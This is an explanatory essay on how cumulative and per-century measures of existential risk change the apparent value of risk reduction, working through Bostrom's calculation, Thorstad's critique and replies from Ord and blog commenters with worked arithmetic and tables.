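# Cumulative and Per-Century Existential Risk: How the Choice of Measure Changes the Apparent Size of an Intervention

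## What do cumulative and per-century risk measure?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are existential risks, but Bostrom expects most of the danger in the foreseeable future to come from human activity, especially new technology.

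The phrase also refers to a quantity, the probability that an existential catastrophe happens within a stated time. Researchers report it in two ways. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a whole horizon, which may be ten centuries or ten million. Per-century risk is the chance of one in a single century, given that humanity survives to the start of that century. Simple arithmetic connects the two, but a reduction in risk that looks tiny in cumulative terms can look enormous in per-century terms, and its estimated value can change by many orders of magnitude.

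Bostrom multiplied a tiny reduction in risk by at least 10¹⁶ possible future lives and got a very large benefit. David Thorstad replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations inflate the value of safety work, partly because they use cumulative risk, while people today can mostly affect the risk in nearby centuries.

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate these probabilities from past cases, as an insurer does for car accidents. Bostrom treats the probability as, roughly, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In this sense, for example, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it.

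### From one century to many

Let r₁ be the risk in this century, r₂ the risk in the next, and so on up to rₙ. Thorstad calls each of these a period risk. Suppose 1,000 worlds all face risks of r₁ = 20%, r₂ = 10% and r₃ = 5%. Catastrophe ends 200 of them in the first century, 10% of the remaining 800 (80 worlds) in the second, and 5% of the remaining 720 (36 worlds) in the third, which leaves 684. The chance of surviving all three centuries is therefore 68.4%, and the cumulative risk is 31.6%. Adding the three percentages would give 35%, which is too high because it applies the later risks to worlds that no longer exist.

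Each step multiplies the surviving share by one minus that century's risk. Over n centuries, the survival probability S and the cumulative risk R are:

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

R = 1 − S

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, bases a model of humanity's prospects on the same product. The centuries need not be independent, because each r is already conditional on survival up to that point.

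Splitting off the first factor gives S = (1 − r₁) × q, where q is the chance of surviving every later century of the horizon, given survival of this one. In the example, q is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

If the risk has the same value r in every century, the product shortens to S = (1 − r)ⁿ, and R = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Some results:

| Risk per century (r) | Centuries (n) | Survival probability (S) | Cumulative risk (R) |
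|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | about 11% | about 89% |
| 1% | 10 | about 90% | about 10% |
| 1% | 100 | about 37% | about 63% |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 0.004% | about 99.996% |
| one in a million | 10 million | about 0.005% | about 99.995% |

A risk of 1% per century over 1,000 centuries and a risk of one in a million per century over ten million centuries give almost the same chance of survival, though the first rate is ten thousand times the second. When r is small, S is close to e^(−nr), so it depends on the per-century risk multiplied by the number of centuries, which is 10 in both cases. Ten million centuries is a billion years, the period for which Bostrom supposes Earth will stay habitable. Sittler calls survival for that long virtually impossible even at a risk of one in a million per century.

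Per-century risk is the chance of catastrophe during a century, given that humanity survives to the start of it. If that risk is a constant 1%, people alive at the start of the thousandth century face a 1% risk during it. Seen from today, the chance that catastrophe strikes in that century is less than one in two million, because humanity would first have to survive the previous 999.

A cumulative figure contains no information about timing. A constant risk of 11.9% per century produces the same 31.6% over three centuries as risks that fall from 20% to 10% to 5%. Sittler also warns against estimating this century's risk and then using it as the risk for the whole future. The error can be large. At a constant risk of one in six per century, cumulative risk reaches 84% after ten centuries.

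### Annual rates and forecasts with an end date

Sittler suggests using the century as a unit because the risk in a shorter period may be too small to think about intuitively, but the same formula works for years. If the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, the probability of surviving a hundred years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The per-century risk is therefore about 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% obtained by adding the annual risks. A per-century risk r corresponds to a constant annual risk of 1 − (1 − r)^(1/100).

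*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) applies this conversion to estimates that cover different spans. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, which converts to 6.89% a century. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate was 19% before 2100, which converts to 20.47% a century because 2100 was only 92 years away. These results don't warrant two decimal places, because the conversion assumes that every year carries the same risk, and the original estimators may not have shared that assumption.

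A forecast "by 2100" is a cumulative risk that builds up over decades. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median answers were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. (With slow progress they were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.) These figures can't be added together, because the 10% already includes the 5%, which includes the 1%. Converted to annual rates, the rapid-progress answers are roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, so the annual risk roughly halves even though the cumulative forecasts rise. The conversion is rough because the medians may come from different people.

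### Estimates of this century's risk

The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in six. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord describes this figure as the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years". In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord recalled the largest component as one in ten, for AI that does not share human aims, with one in 30 for pandemics and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. By then Ord thought that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but that none of the numbers had changed much. Aird quotes the book's caution that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude.

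Aird also lists a second estimate from *The Precipice*, that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. If the chance of surviving for good is at least 50%, and the chance of surviving the next hundred years is five in six, then q, the chance of surviving all later centuries if we survive this one, must be at least 60%. A constant risk of one in six per century would push the chance of survival below one half within four centuries, so Ord's two estimates are consistent only if the risk later falls a great deal.

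The periods that risk estimates cover are easy to confuse. Ord's original estimate of one in six covered a hundred years, but a 2025 interview page, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, applies it to "this century", which then had about 75 years left.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a higher figure. It gives estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from 59 people who attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in the field. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The period is about 74 years, and at a steady rate, a 25% risk over that time is equivalent to about 32% over a century. According to the write-up, the respondents are self-selected and likely to have already concluded that these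 risks deserve attention.

Other groups give lower estimates. Assuming rapid AI progress again, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15%, though this is a much less severe outcome than extinction. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, which may explain part of the gap between the two surveys, but the choice of respondents probably matters too. According to Aird, the median user of the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019 gave a 1% chance that no humans would be alive at the start of 2100. Because these estimates vary so widely, it makes sense to try several values of r₁, and Thorstad works through cases at 20% and 1% a century.

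### Reductions and expected value

Cutting a 20% risk by 10% can mean two things. A relative reduction removes a fraction f of the risk, here a tenth of 20%, and leaves 18%. An absolute reduction subtracts an amount d, here ten percentage points, and leaves 10%. If the starting risk is r, then d = f × r, so the same relative reduction is smaller in absolute terms when the starting risk is lower. For example, cutting a 1% risk by a tenth removes only a tenth of a percentage point. Thorstad points out that people usually mean a relative reduction when they talk about reducing a risk, whereas Bostrom's calculation makes sense only with an absolute one.

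An estimate of existential risk can fall because someone reduced the risk or because researchers learned that it had been smaller all along. Ord's example is climate change, where both happened. Lower emissions than "business as usual" made the extreme outcomes less likely. Separately, climate scientists narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which also lowered Ord's estimate. Only the first kind of change counts as the effect of an intervention on risk.

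Most of this literature compares interventions by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. In the three-century example, humanity completes the first century with probability 0.80, the second with probability 0.72 and the third with probability 0.684. If each completed century is worth 1 and nothing after extinction has any value, the expected value is the sum of these probabilities, 2.204, or about 2.2 centuries. This is the average over those 1,000 worlds, not a prediction of when humanity will end.

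If this century's risk, r₁, falls from 20% to 19% and the later risks stay the same, the three probabilities rise to 0.81, 0.729 and about 0.693. Their sum rises to about 2.232, a gain of nearly 0.028 of a century, or a little under three years.

Expected value depends on when the risk occurs, which cumulative risk does not measure. The constant risk of 11.9% gives the same R as the falling sequence but has a higher expected value, 2.34 centuries, because more worlds survive the early years. Sittler's full model also multiplies the chance of reaching each century by the number of people (or other beings that matter morally) expected to live in it and by the average value of their lives.

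### Catastrophe as extinction

The models in this debate generally treat an existential catastrophe as human extinction. Thorstad does so for three reasons: many of the estimates he examines are already limited to extinction, the value that remains after other catastrophes may be comparatively small, and including them would make the mathematics much more complicated.

Bostrom's wider category also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is possible. It includes flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal form that nobody can repair, and subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilisation has good prospects but permanently loses them.

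Sittler's model shows what the restriction to extinction leaves out. Extinction lowers the chance of reaching later centuries. A stable worldwide tyranny may leave that chance unchanged but lower the value of the lives in those centuries, possibly below zero, while a failure to spread into space lowers the number of lives. A model that includes only extinction assigns a future under the tyranny the full value of survival. The product formula still works for the wider category, since a permanent loss of potential, like extinction, can happen only once. But assigning zero value to everything afterwards is a fair approximation if Thorstad is right that little value would remain, and a poor one if the future would be worse than no future.

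Ord's one in six covers all existential catastrophes, not just extinction. The summit survey's 25% includes disempowerment, which several respondents did not consider necessarily an existential catastrophe, and one of them put extinction alone below 10%. Both figures are therefore probably too high to use as r₁ in an extinction model.

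## How can the same reduction look tiny and enormous?

The calculation at the centre of the dispute starts from two assumptions. The first, which Bostrom takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The second is that at least a billion people could live here sustainably. A population of a billion over a billion years gives 10¹⁸ years of human life. At a hundred years per life, that is 10¹⁶ lives, or a billion in each of ten million centuries.

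Bostrom then considers a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is one chance in a hundred, so a millionth of one is one chance in a hundred million, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

On these assumptions, a cut far too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

The multiplication also relies on a moral view. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. Thorstad accepts a broadly similar view for the sake of argument, so their disagreement over this calculation is about risk.

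The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is the most conservative of Bostrom's estimates, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. An estimate that includes both comes to at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom argues, cutting existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives. (The multiplication gives 10³⁰, so the printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion.) From these numbers Bostrom draws a rule of thumb called maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

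### The trivial model

Bostrom's calculation has a simple form:

V = (1 − R) × A

Here V is the expected value of the future, R is the cumulative risk, and A is the value of a future in which humanity reaches its full potential, in this case 10¹⁶ lives. If R falls by 10⁻⁸, V rises by 10⁻⁸ × A, whatever the starting level of R. A fall from 50% to 49.999999% is worth as much as a fall from 99.999999% to 99.999998%.

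Sittler, whom some writers cite as Tom Adamczewski, discussed this formula in 2018 and, following Ord, called it the "trivial model". According to Sittler, people often use it informally to justify work on extinction risk, because they judge A to be so large that almost any cut in R beats every other altruistic project.

Sittler thinks the model is unhelpful because nobody has much intuitive grasp of either A or R. A civilisation that lasts 1,000 centuries and then dies out may not have reached its full potential, but it is clearly better than nothing, and the formula gives it no value. Even if success really were all or nothing, R would be the total risk of failure over the whole future. That is hard to estimate, and it is even harder to estimate how any particular action would affect it.

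Readers of Bostrom's article could easily make the mistake Sittler warns against and treat R as r₁. On the first page, Bostrom reports that typical estimates of existential risk in this century are 10–20%. A few pages later, he gives the value of reducing "existential risk" without specifying a period. Anyone who still has the 10–20% in mind will take a reduction of 10⁻⁸ to be a tiny fraction of this century's risk.

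How much the slip matters depends on q, the chance of surviving every later century. Since S = (1 − r₁) × q, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises the chance of a full future by only 10⁻⁸ × q. If q is 60%, the lowest value consistent with Ord's two estimates, the trivial model gives 6 × 10⁷ lives instead of 10⁸, so the slip is harmless. But if every later century carries a 20% risk, q is about 10 to the power −969,100, and the cut adds essentially nothing to the chance of lasting a billion years.

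*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) questions the same all-or-nothing picture on different grounds. Its argument against maxipok is that many actions can change the long-term future without changing existential risk. It argues that a sole focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures fell into two sharply separated groups by value. Multiplying a single A by a single probability works only if futures are divided in that way.

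### Why count risk over the whole future?

Bostrom has a good reason for using a cumulative figure, because it measures the chance of getting what he values. Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the second also destroys what may be almost all of civilised history. If most of the loss lies in the far future, then a measure of safety should include the chance of reaching it.

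The risk for one century can fall while the chance of surviving all of them stays the same. Take the earlier example, with risks of 20%, 10% and 5% over three centuries, and suppose that a government delays a dangerous technology by a hundred years. This century's risk halves to 10%, but next century's doubles to 20%. The chance of surviving all three is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68.4%, the same as before. The delay does some good, because 100 more worlds in every 1,000 get through the first century, but it doesn't change the chance of surviving past the second.

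The cumulative measure also makes it possible to compare actions whose effects arrive at different times. For example, Bostrom claims that saving a billion lives would have indirect effects on "the total cumulative amount of existential risk", and that these effects, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. These effects might occur in any century, so a figure for this century alone could not include them all.

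### Thorstad's restatement

Thorstad does not dispute the multiplication. In the blog version of the argument, reposted with readers' comments as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), Thorstad calls Bostrom's estimate "not strictly speaking false" but "badly misleading". Thorstad restates the cumulative figure as a risk per century.

For an action to earn credit for a 10⁻⁸ share of all 10¹⁶ lives, it must raise the chance that humanity survives the full billion years by 10⁻⁸. No probability can start below zero, so after the rise the chance of survival must be at least 10⁻⁸. If each of the ten million centuries has the same risk r, this means:

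(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

The natural logarithm of 10⁻⁸ is about −18.42, so the number of centuries multiplied by r can be at most 18.42. r is therefore at most 1.84 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 543,000 per century. Thorstad's paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is the answer for a survival chance of 10⁻⁷. The slip doesn't affect the argument, since both numbers are a little above one in a million.

Thorstad compares this rate with the 15–20% that many people in the field estimate for the present century. To get from 20% to 1.84 × 10⁻⁶, risk has to fall by a factor of about 109,000. Thorstad calls this drop "not small, but instead very large".

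At a constant 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving ten million centuries has more than 969,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit, so the cumulative risk begins with more than 969,000 nines. After the 109,000-fold fall in per-century risk, the cumulative risk is 0.99999999, a reduction of almost exactly 10⁻⁸. Per century, the same change is an absolute reduction of just under 20 percentage points and a relative reduction of 99.999%.

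The required fall depends on where risk starts. It is about 5,400-fold from 1% per century and 54-fold from 0.01%. Once r is near one in a million, fairly small further reductions greatly raise the chance of a full future. Another 27-fold fall, to one in 14 million per century, would raise the chance of lasting a billion years from one in a hundred million to one in two.

### Size and control

Thorstad makes two objections to the cumulative measure. First, an astronomically large fall in risk per century can appear as a tiny fall in cumulative risk. Second, people alive today may be able to reduce risk in this century and perhaps in nearby ones, but they have much less influence over risk a million centuries away.

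The complaint about size could be right even if the complaint about control were wrong, and vice versa. If someone could set the risk in every future century, the complaint about control would disappear, but a 109,000-fold cut would still be enormous. The cut needed in the distant centuries might instead be tiny but still impossible for anyone to make. Only the complaint about size depends on the chance of a very long future being close to zero to begin with.

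In *David Thorstad*, a later bioethics podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad argues that people are inconsistent: they use cumulative risk to say how valuable a reduction would be, but the risk in this century to say how feasible it is. They suggest that humanity could manage to take 1% off this century's risk, then count a share of the next billion years as the benefit. Thorstad thinks anyone who states the value in cumulative terms should state the difficulty in cumulative terms too.

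This is Sittler's warning about R and r₁ in another form. It holds whether later risk is high or low, because converting between the two measures requires supplying a value for q.

### The starting point

Thorstad's calculation gives the level that risk must reach, but it gives the size of the change only if risk is now about 20% in every century. Suppose, over a shorter horizon of a hundred centuries, that someone wants to add one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving them all. If risk is a constant 20% per century, that chance is almost zero, and raising it to 1% means cutting the risk in every century to 4.5%. If risk is a constant 0.69% per century, the chance is 50%, and raising it to 51% means cutting the risk in every century to 0.67%.

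A reader named Dan Keys raised the problem in the comments on Eevee and Thorstad. Keys already thought that humanity had a better than 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the next billion years, and asked whether the required fall had already happened. Thorstad replied that this is a fairly strong claim about risk per century, and that Bostrom was considering a further cut of 10⁻⁸ from the current level of cumulative risk. One could calculate how much per-century risk would have to change to achieve that cut from any starting level. Thorstad called that "a more general and interesting way to do the math", but had left it out because it is slightly harder and most academic readers would already find a risk of one in a million per century implausible.

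Neither of them did the calculation, but it is short. Suppose the chance of surviving all ten million centuries is one half. Since S is close to e^(−nr), the product nr starts at 0.693, and r is about one in 14 million. Adding 10⁻⁸ to a chance of one half multiplies it by 1.00000002, so nr has to fall by 0.00000002, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ of its starting value. A relative cut in r of roughly three parts in a hundred million, applied in every century, therefore gives the gain Bostrom describes.

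The same method works for other starting points:

| Constant risk per century at the start | Chance of surviving ten million centuries | Relative cut in every century that adds 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| about one in a billion | 99% | 1 part in a million |
| one in 14 million | 50% | 3 parts in 100 million |
| one in 2.2 million | 1% | 2 parts in 10 million |
| one in 724,000 | one in a million | 0.07% |
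| one in 543,000 | one in 100 million | 4% |
| 0.01% | about 10^−434 | 98% |
| 1% | about 10^−43,648 | 99.98% |
| 20% | about 10^−969,100 | 99.999% |

The first row needs a larger cut than the second because so little risk remains to remove. The cumulative gain and its value in the trivial model are the same in every row. The required cut ranges from a few parts in a hundred million to nearly all of the risk, and most of that change happens between per-century risks of one in 543,000 and one in 10,000.

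Several rows correspond to views that people hold. Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in two chance of fulfilling its potential is close to the second row. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Sittler quotes, thought it overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years below 1%, the figure in the third row. Sittler was not persuaded, because surviving that long means surviving ten million centuries in a row, and a very low probability of doing so does not look overconfident. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a tiny change for Ord or Beckstead but an enormous one for anybody who expects a 20% risk in every century.

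Keys suggested dividing the future into two stages instead. In Keys's example, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. The overall chance is therefore one in a million. Even with this very pessimistic outlook, if people today can affect only the first stage, they need only a modest change to add 10⁻⁸ to the overall chance, raising the chance of surviving the next thousand years from 1% to 1.01%.

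### What the average conceals

Thorstad told Keys that a constant rate can serve as a rough average over all centuries, which works well only if risk varies little. In an extreme case, where risk is 20% for 82 centuries and zero afterwards, the chance of survival is 0.8⁸², or slightly more than 10⁻⁸. This meets the condition in Thorstad's calculation, although none of those 82 centuries has a risk anywhere near one in a million. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad says that risk would have to fall by five orders of magnitude "in every century without fail", which is more than the arithmetic requires.

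The same problem affects another point in Thorstad's paper. Thorstad calculates that if the present generation runs a one in ten risk and the target is one in a million per century, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to offset it. This is correct for the average, since 0.1 divided by 100,000 is one in a million. But a one in ten risk now lowers the chance of a full future by a tenth, whether the later centuries are safe or dangerous, so later generations can't offset that loss by being careful.

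Thorstad's restatement also inherits a fault from the trivial model, which counts only futures that last the full billion years. If risk fell to one in 543,000 per century, humanity would survive about 540,000 centuries on average. At a billion lives a century, that is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, or five million times the 10⁸ in Bostrom's calculation. The model leaves out almost all of these lives because they are in futures that end before the billion years are up.

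At a constant 20% risk per century, by contrast, the expected future is four centuries long and contains 4 × 10⁹ lives, as Thorstad also calculates. Even in a world this dangerous, permanently cutting the risk from 20% to 19.6% per century would lengthen the expected future by a tenth of a century and add 10⁸ lives. Those extra lives come mostly from the next few dozen centuries, and the chance of lasting a billion years contributes almost nothing. A gain of 10⁻⁸ in that chance and a gain of 10⁸ expected lives are equivalent in the trivial model, but they are very different once shorter futures count.

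### Is it a mistake?

Ord objected to the word "mistake" in comments on a forum post of Thorstad's paper. The paper's title alludes to Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which criticised arithmetic built into common-sense morality. One of Parfit's targets was the "share of the total" view, on which each of four people who together save a hundred lives is credited with saving 25. Ord saw nothing comparable in Thorstad's paper. Thorstad accepts the moral mathematics, a large expected-value sum over the wellbeing of all future people, but disagrees with assumptions about how risk and population change over time. Ord thought Thorstad's own assumptions were more misleading than the ones they replaced, and found the framing a bit insulting to colleagues.

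Ord agrees that surviving for a billion years requires a very low average risk, which he puts at roughly one in a billion per year. (This is stricter than Thorstad's threshold of one in 54 million per year, because it gives a 37% chance of surviving that long instead of one in a hundred million.) Ord argues that risks this low occur in nature, since the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has survived for 500 million years. One surviving lineage is weak evidence of low risk when so many others have died out, but Ord only needs such a low risk to be possible. He thinks Bostrom's estimate passes the check if there is even a one in a million chance that humanity's risk falls to that level, whether or not the intervention causes the fall.

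If humanity's chance of a full future were one in a million, the intervention would have to raise that chance by 1% in relative terms to produce a gain of 10⁻⁸. That is a lot to ask of a single project, though far less than a 109,000-fold cut in risk.

Thorstad's position is milder than his paper's title suggests. He accepts in the paper that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, and he says in the interview with Pierson and Gibert that he and Bostrom "both said true things". Ord is therefore right that the calculation contains no error of arithmetic or logic. But it leaves out a premise about later risk that readers need to judge how hard it would be to cut risk by 10⁻⁸.

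Supporters of the calculation now tend to state the premise openly. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that people should give some real credence to a future where the risk per century is close to zero, perhaps because of very advanced AI. A commenter, mhendric, replied that this changes the argument, which originally assumed a dangerous technology and a very large future population. It now also assumes that the technology, in good hands, would remove almost every other risk, and people who doubt this will find the case much less attractive.

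The two sides also disagree about which assumption needs defending. In a comment on another part of Thorstad's paper, Ord wrote that continued high risk would be a more contentious assumption than a decline. Another reader asked why, and suggested that this was the central disagreement. Thorstad had told Keys that "assignments of probability are not arguments", so anyone who expects very low future risk should give reasons for it. Anyone who assumes a constant 20% risk per century should do the same, because that assumption extends an estimate for one century to the next ten million.

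## Must an intervention lower risk in later centuries too?

Thorstad's 109,000-fold fall in risk has to hold, on average, for ten million centuries, nearly all of which people today can't influence. The main reply is that people today don't have to produce that fall. An action that makes only this century safer also raises the chance of surviving the full billion years, because humanity has to survive this century to reach any later one.

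The reply follows from the formula S = (1 − r₁) × q, where q is the later survival chance. If an action subtracts d from this century's risk and doesn't change q, the new chance of survival is (1 − r₁ + d) × q. The difference is:

gain in S = d × q

In the three-century example, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% saves ten worlds out of every 1,000. Since q is 85.5%, between eight and nine of those ten also survive the next two centuries.

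q is therefore the exchange rate between the two measures. In this example, a percentage point off this century's risk buys 0.855 of a percentage point of cumulative survival. If q is close to one, the two measures nearly agree. If q is close to zero, even a large cut in this century's risk barely changes the cumulative figure.

The formula assumes that the action doesn't raise later risk. The government that delays a dangerous technology by a century doesn't increase S, because the delay also lowers q, from 85.5% to 76%. The worlds an action saves also may not be typical. A world that only just avoids a catastrophe may have worse governments or more dangerous weapons than a world that was never close to one. In that case, the right exchange rate is the later survival chance of the saved worlds, which could be lower than the average.

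Dan Keys's two-stage example, from the comments on Eevee and Thorstad, uses the same formula with a first stage of a thousand years and a q of 0.01%. That is why raising the chance of surviving that stage from 1% to 1.01% was enough. If the risk is the same in every century, a 1% chance of surviving ten centuries means a risk of 36.9% in each. If the whole improvement came in this century, this century's risk would have to fall to 36.3%.

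Keys's numbers imply a very safe distant future, even though they look gloomy. A 0.01% chance of surviving almost ten million centuries requires an average risk of about one in 1.1 million per century. Risk therefore falls about 400,000-fold after the first thousand years. That drop is steeper than the one Thorstad called "very large", but in Keys's example the action doesn't have to cause it.

### Is a one in a million chance enough?

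Ord made the same point when he told Thorstad that a one in a million chance of very low later risk would be enough, but he did not work out how much this century's risk would then have to fall. If q is one in a million, the required cut is 10⁻⁸ divided by 10⁻⁶, or one percentage point. That would lower Ord's estimate for this century from 16.7% to 15.7%, removing about 6% of the risk. A very large international effort might achieve this, but the cut is a million times bigger than the "one millionth of one percentage point" in Bostrom's article. Even one percentage point is slightly too low. If risk falls to exactly one in a billion per year, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting a billion years, so a one in a million chance of reaching that level makes q about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and raises the required cut to 2.7 percentage points.

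Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by 10⁻⁸. If q, the chance of very low risk in later centuries, is one in a million, the project adds 10⁻¹⁴ to the chance of a full future. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ lives gives 100 lives, whereas Bostrom's calculation gives a hundred million. A cumulative gain of 10⁻⁸ is still possible with this q, but it would require cutting this century's risk by 10⁻², or one percentage point.

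Ord doesn't think the chance is that low. He told Thorstad that his best guess was "much higher", and his two estimates in *The Precipice*, one in six for the next hundred years and one in two for fulfilling humanity's potential, imply a q of about 0.6. With that q, a cumulative gain of 10⁻⁸ requires cutting this century's risk by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 60 million. The estimates are rough, but even if q were ten times lower, the required cut would still be tiny, at about one in six million.

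None of the participants published a full set of these conversions. The next table gives some, using Bostrom's billion years and 10¹⁶ lives:

| Later survival chance (q) | Average later risk per century | Cut in this century's risk that adds 10⁻⁸ to S | Value of cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | one in 20 million | one in 60 million | 60 million lives |
| 10% | one in 4.3 million | one in 10 million | 10 million lives |
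| 1% | one in 2.2 million | one in a million | 1 million lives |
| one in 10,000 | one in 1.1 million | 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 lives |
| one in a million | one in 724,000 | 1 percentage point | 100 lives |
| one in 17 million | one in 601,000 | 16.7 percentage points | 6 lives |

The last row is a limit. An action that affects only this century can add at most r₁ × q to S, because it can't remove more risk than there is. If r₁ is one in six and q is below one in 17 million, removing all of this century's risk would add less than 10⁻⁸ to the chance of a full future. For values of q that low, Thorstad is right that an action would also have to lower risk in later centuries to add 10⁻⁸ or more. If r₁ is instead 1%, the one-percentage-point reduction required under Ord's figure of one in a million would eliminate all of this century's risk.

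The average later risk in the last row, one in 601,000 per century, is close to the one in 543,000 that Thorstad's calculation requires. The figures are similar because there is almost no chance of lasting ten million centuries if the risk is much higher. Thorstad presented this low risk as something the intervention must achieve, but in the reply it is a condition that later centuries must meet, for whatever reason, before work on this century's risk can add 10⁻⁸ to S.

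q is also very sensitive. Between the top and bottom rows, later risk rises by a factor of about 33, and the value of the same cut falls by a factor of ten million. Nobody can tell a future risk of one in 20 million per century from one of one in 601,000. Part of this sensitivity comes from the trivial model, which gives no credit for a future that lasts 900 million years and then ends. If shorter futures count, the expected number of later centuries falls from about 7.8 million in the top row to about 600,000 in the bottom one, a factor of only 13.

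### Benton's ten dangerous centuries

Joe Benton, another reader of Thorstad's blog post, built a model that does count shorter futures. In the comments on Eevee and Thorstad, Benton objected to the assumption that risk is the same in every century. Benton gave at least a 5% chance that humanity is in a fairly short dangerous period and that a much longer safe one will follow.

In Benton's example, humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in each of ten centuries, after which the risk drops to one in a million per century. The chance of surviving the dangerous period is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A civilisation that survives it lasts another million centuries on average, which comes to 10¹⁵ lives at Bostrom's billion lives per century. The expected value of the future is therefore about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ lives, as Benton says.

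Benton then supposed that someone cuts this century's risk by one part in 100 million in relative terms. He valued the cut at about 1.4 million lives, or 70,000 after multiplying by the 5% credence.

The first of these figures doesn't follow from the model. A relative cut of 10⁻⁸ in a 10% risk is an absolute cut of 10⁻⁹. The worlds it saves still have to survive nine more dangerous centuries, which they do with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and those that succeed can expect 10¹⁵ lives:

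10⁻⁹ × 0.39 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 390,000 lives

If the cut of 10⁻⁸ is absolute, the answer is ten times larger, or 3.9 million lives. Benton's figure lies between the two. He probably multiplied an absolute cut by 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and then by 39%, which gives about 1.4 million but counts the dangerous centuries twice. With the 5% credence, the corrected values are about 19,000 lives for a relative cut and 190,000 for an absolute one.

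Benton's results are much smaller than Bostrom's, though he called them "somewhat smaller". Bostrom's hundred million is about 1,400 times Benton's 70,000, and about 5,000 times the corrected figure of 19,000 for a relative cut. The error doesn't damage Benton's main point. A change of one part in 100 million to a single century's risk is far too small for anyone to notice, and if it is worth even roughly 19,000 lives, larger cuts would be worth a great deal. On the same assumptions, removing one thousandth of this century's risk would be worth about two billion lives.

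In this model, the value of the action depends heavily on how long the safe period lasts. If the later risk were one in 10,000 per century instead of one in a million, the safe period would last 10,000 centuries on average, and every value above would be a hundred times smaller, even though the action and the dangerous centuries would be the same.

### What would later centuries have to be like?

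For q to take one of the larger values, natural risks as well as human-made ones must be very low in the distant future. Ord's estimates in Aird's database put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption and one in a million for an asteroid or comet. If the volcanic risk stayed at that level for ten million centuries, the chance of surviving it would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The chance of surviving the asteroid and comet risk over the same period would be about 0.005%. So a q of 60% requires either that these natural risks are much lower than Ord's estimates or that later generations learn to prevent almost all such disasters.

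Risks in later centuries may well be lower. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord puts natural risk at roughly one in 10,000 per century at most, and possibly far less. He concedes that no complex species has lasted a billion years, partly because complex life is younger than that.

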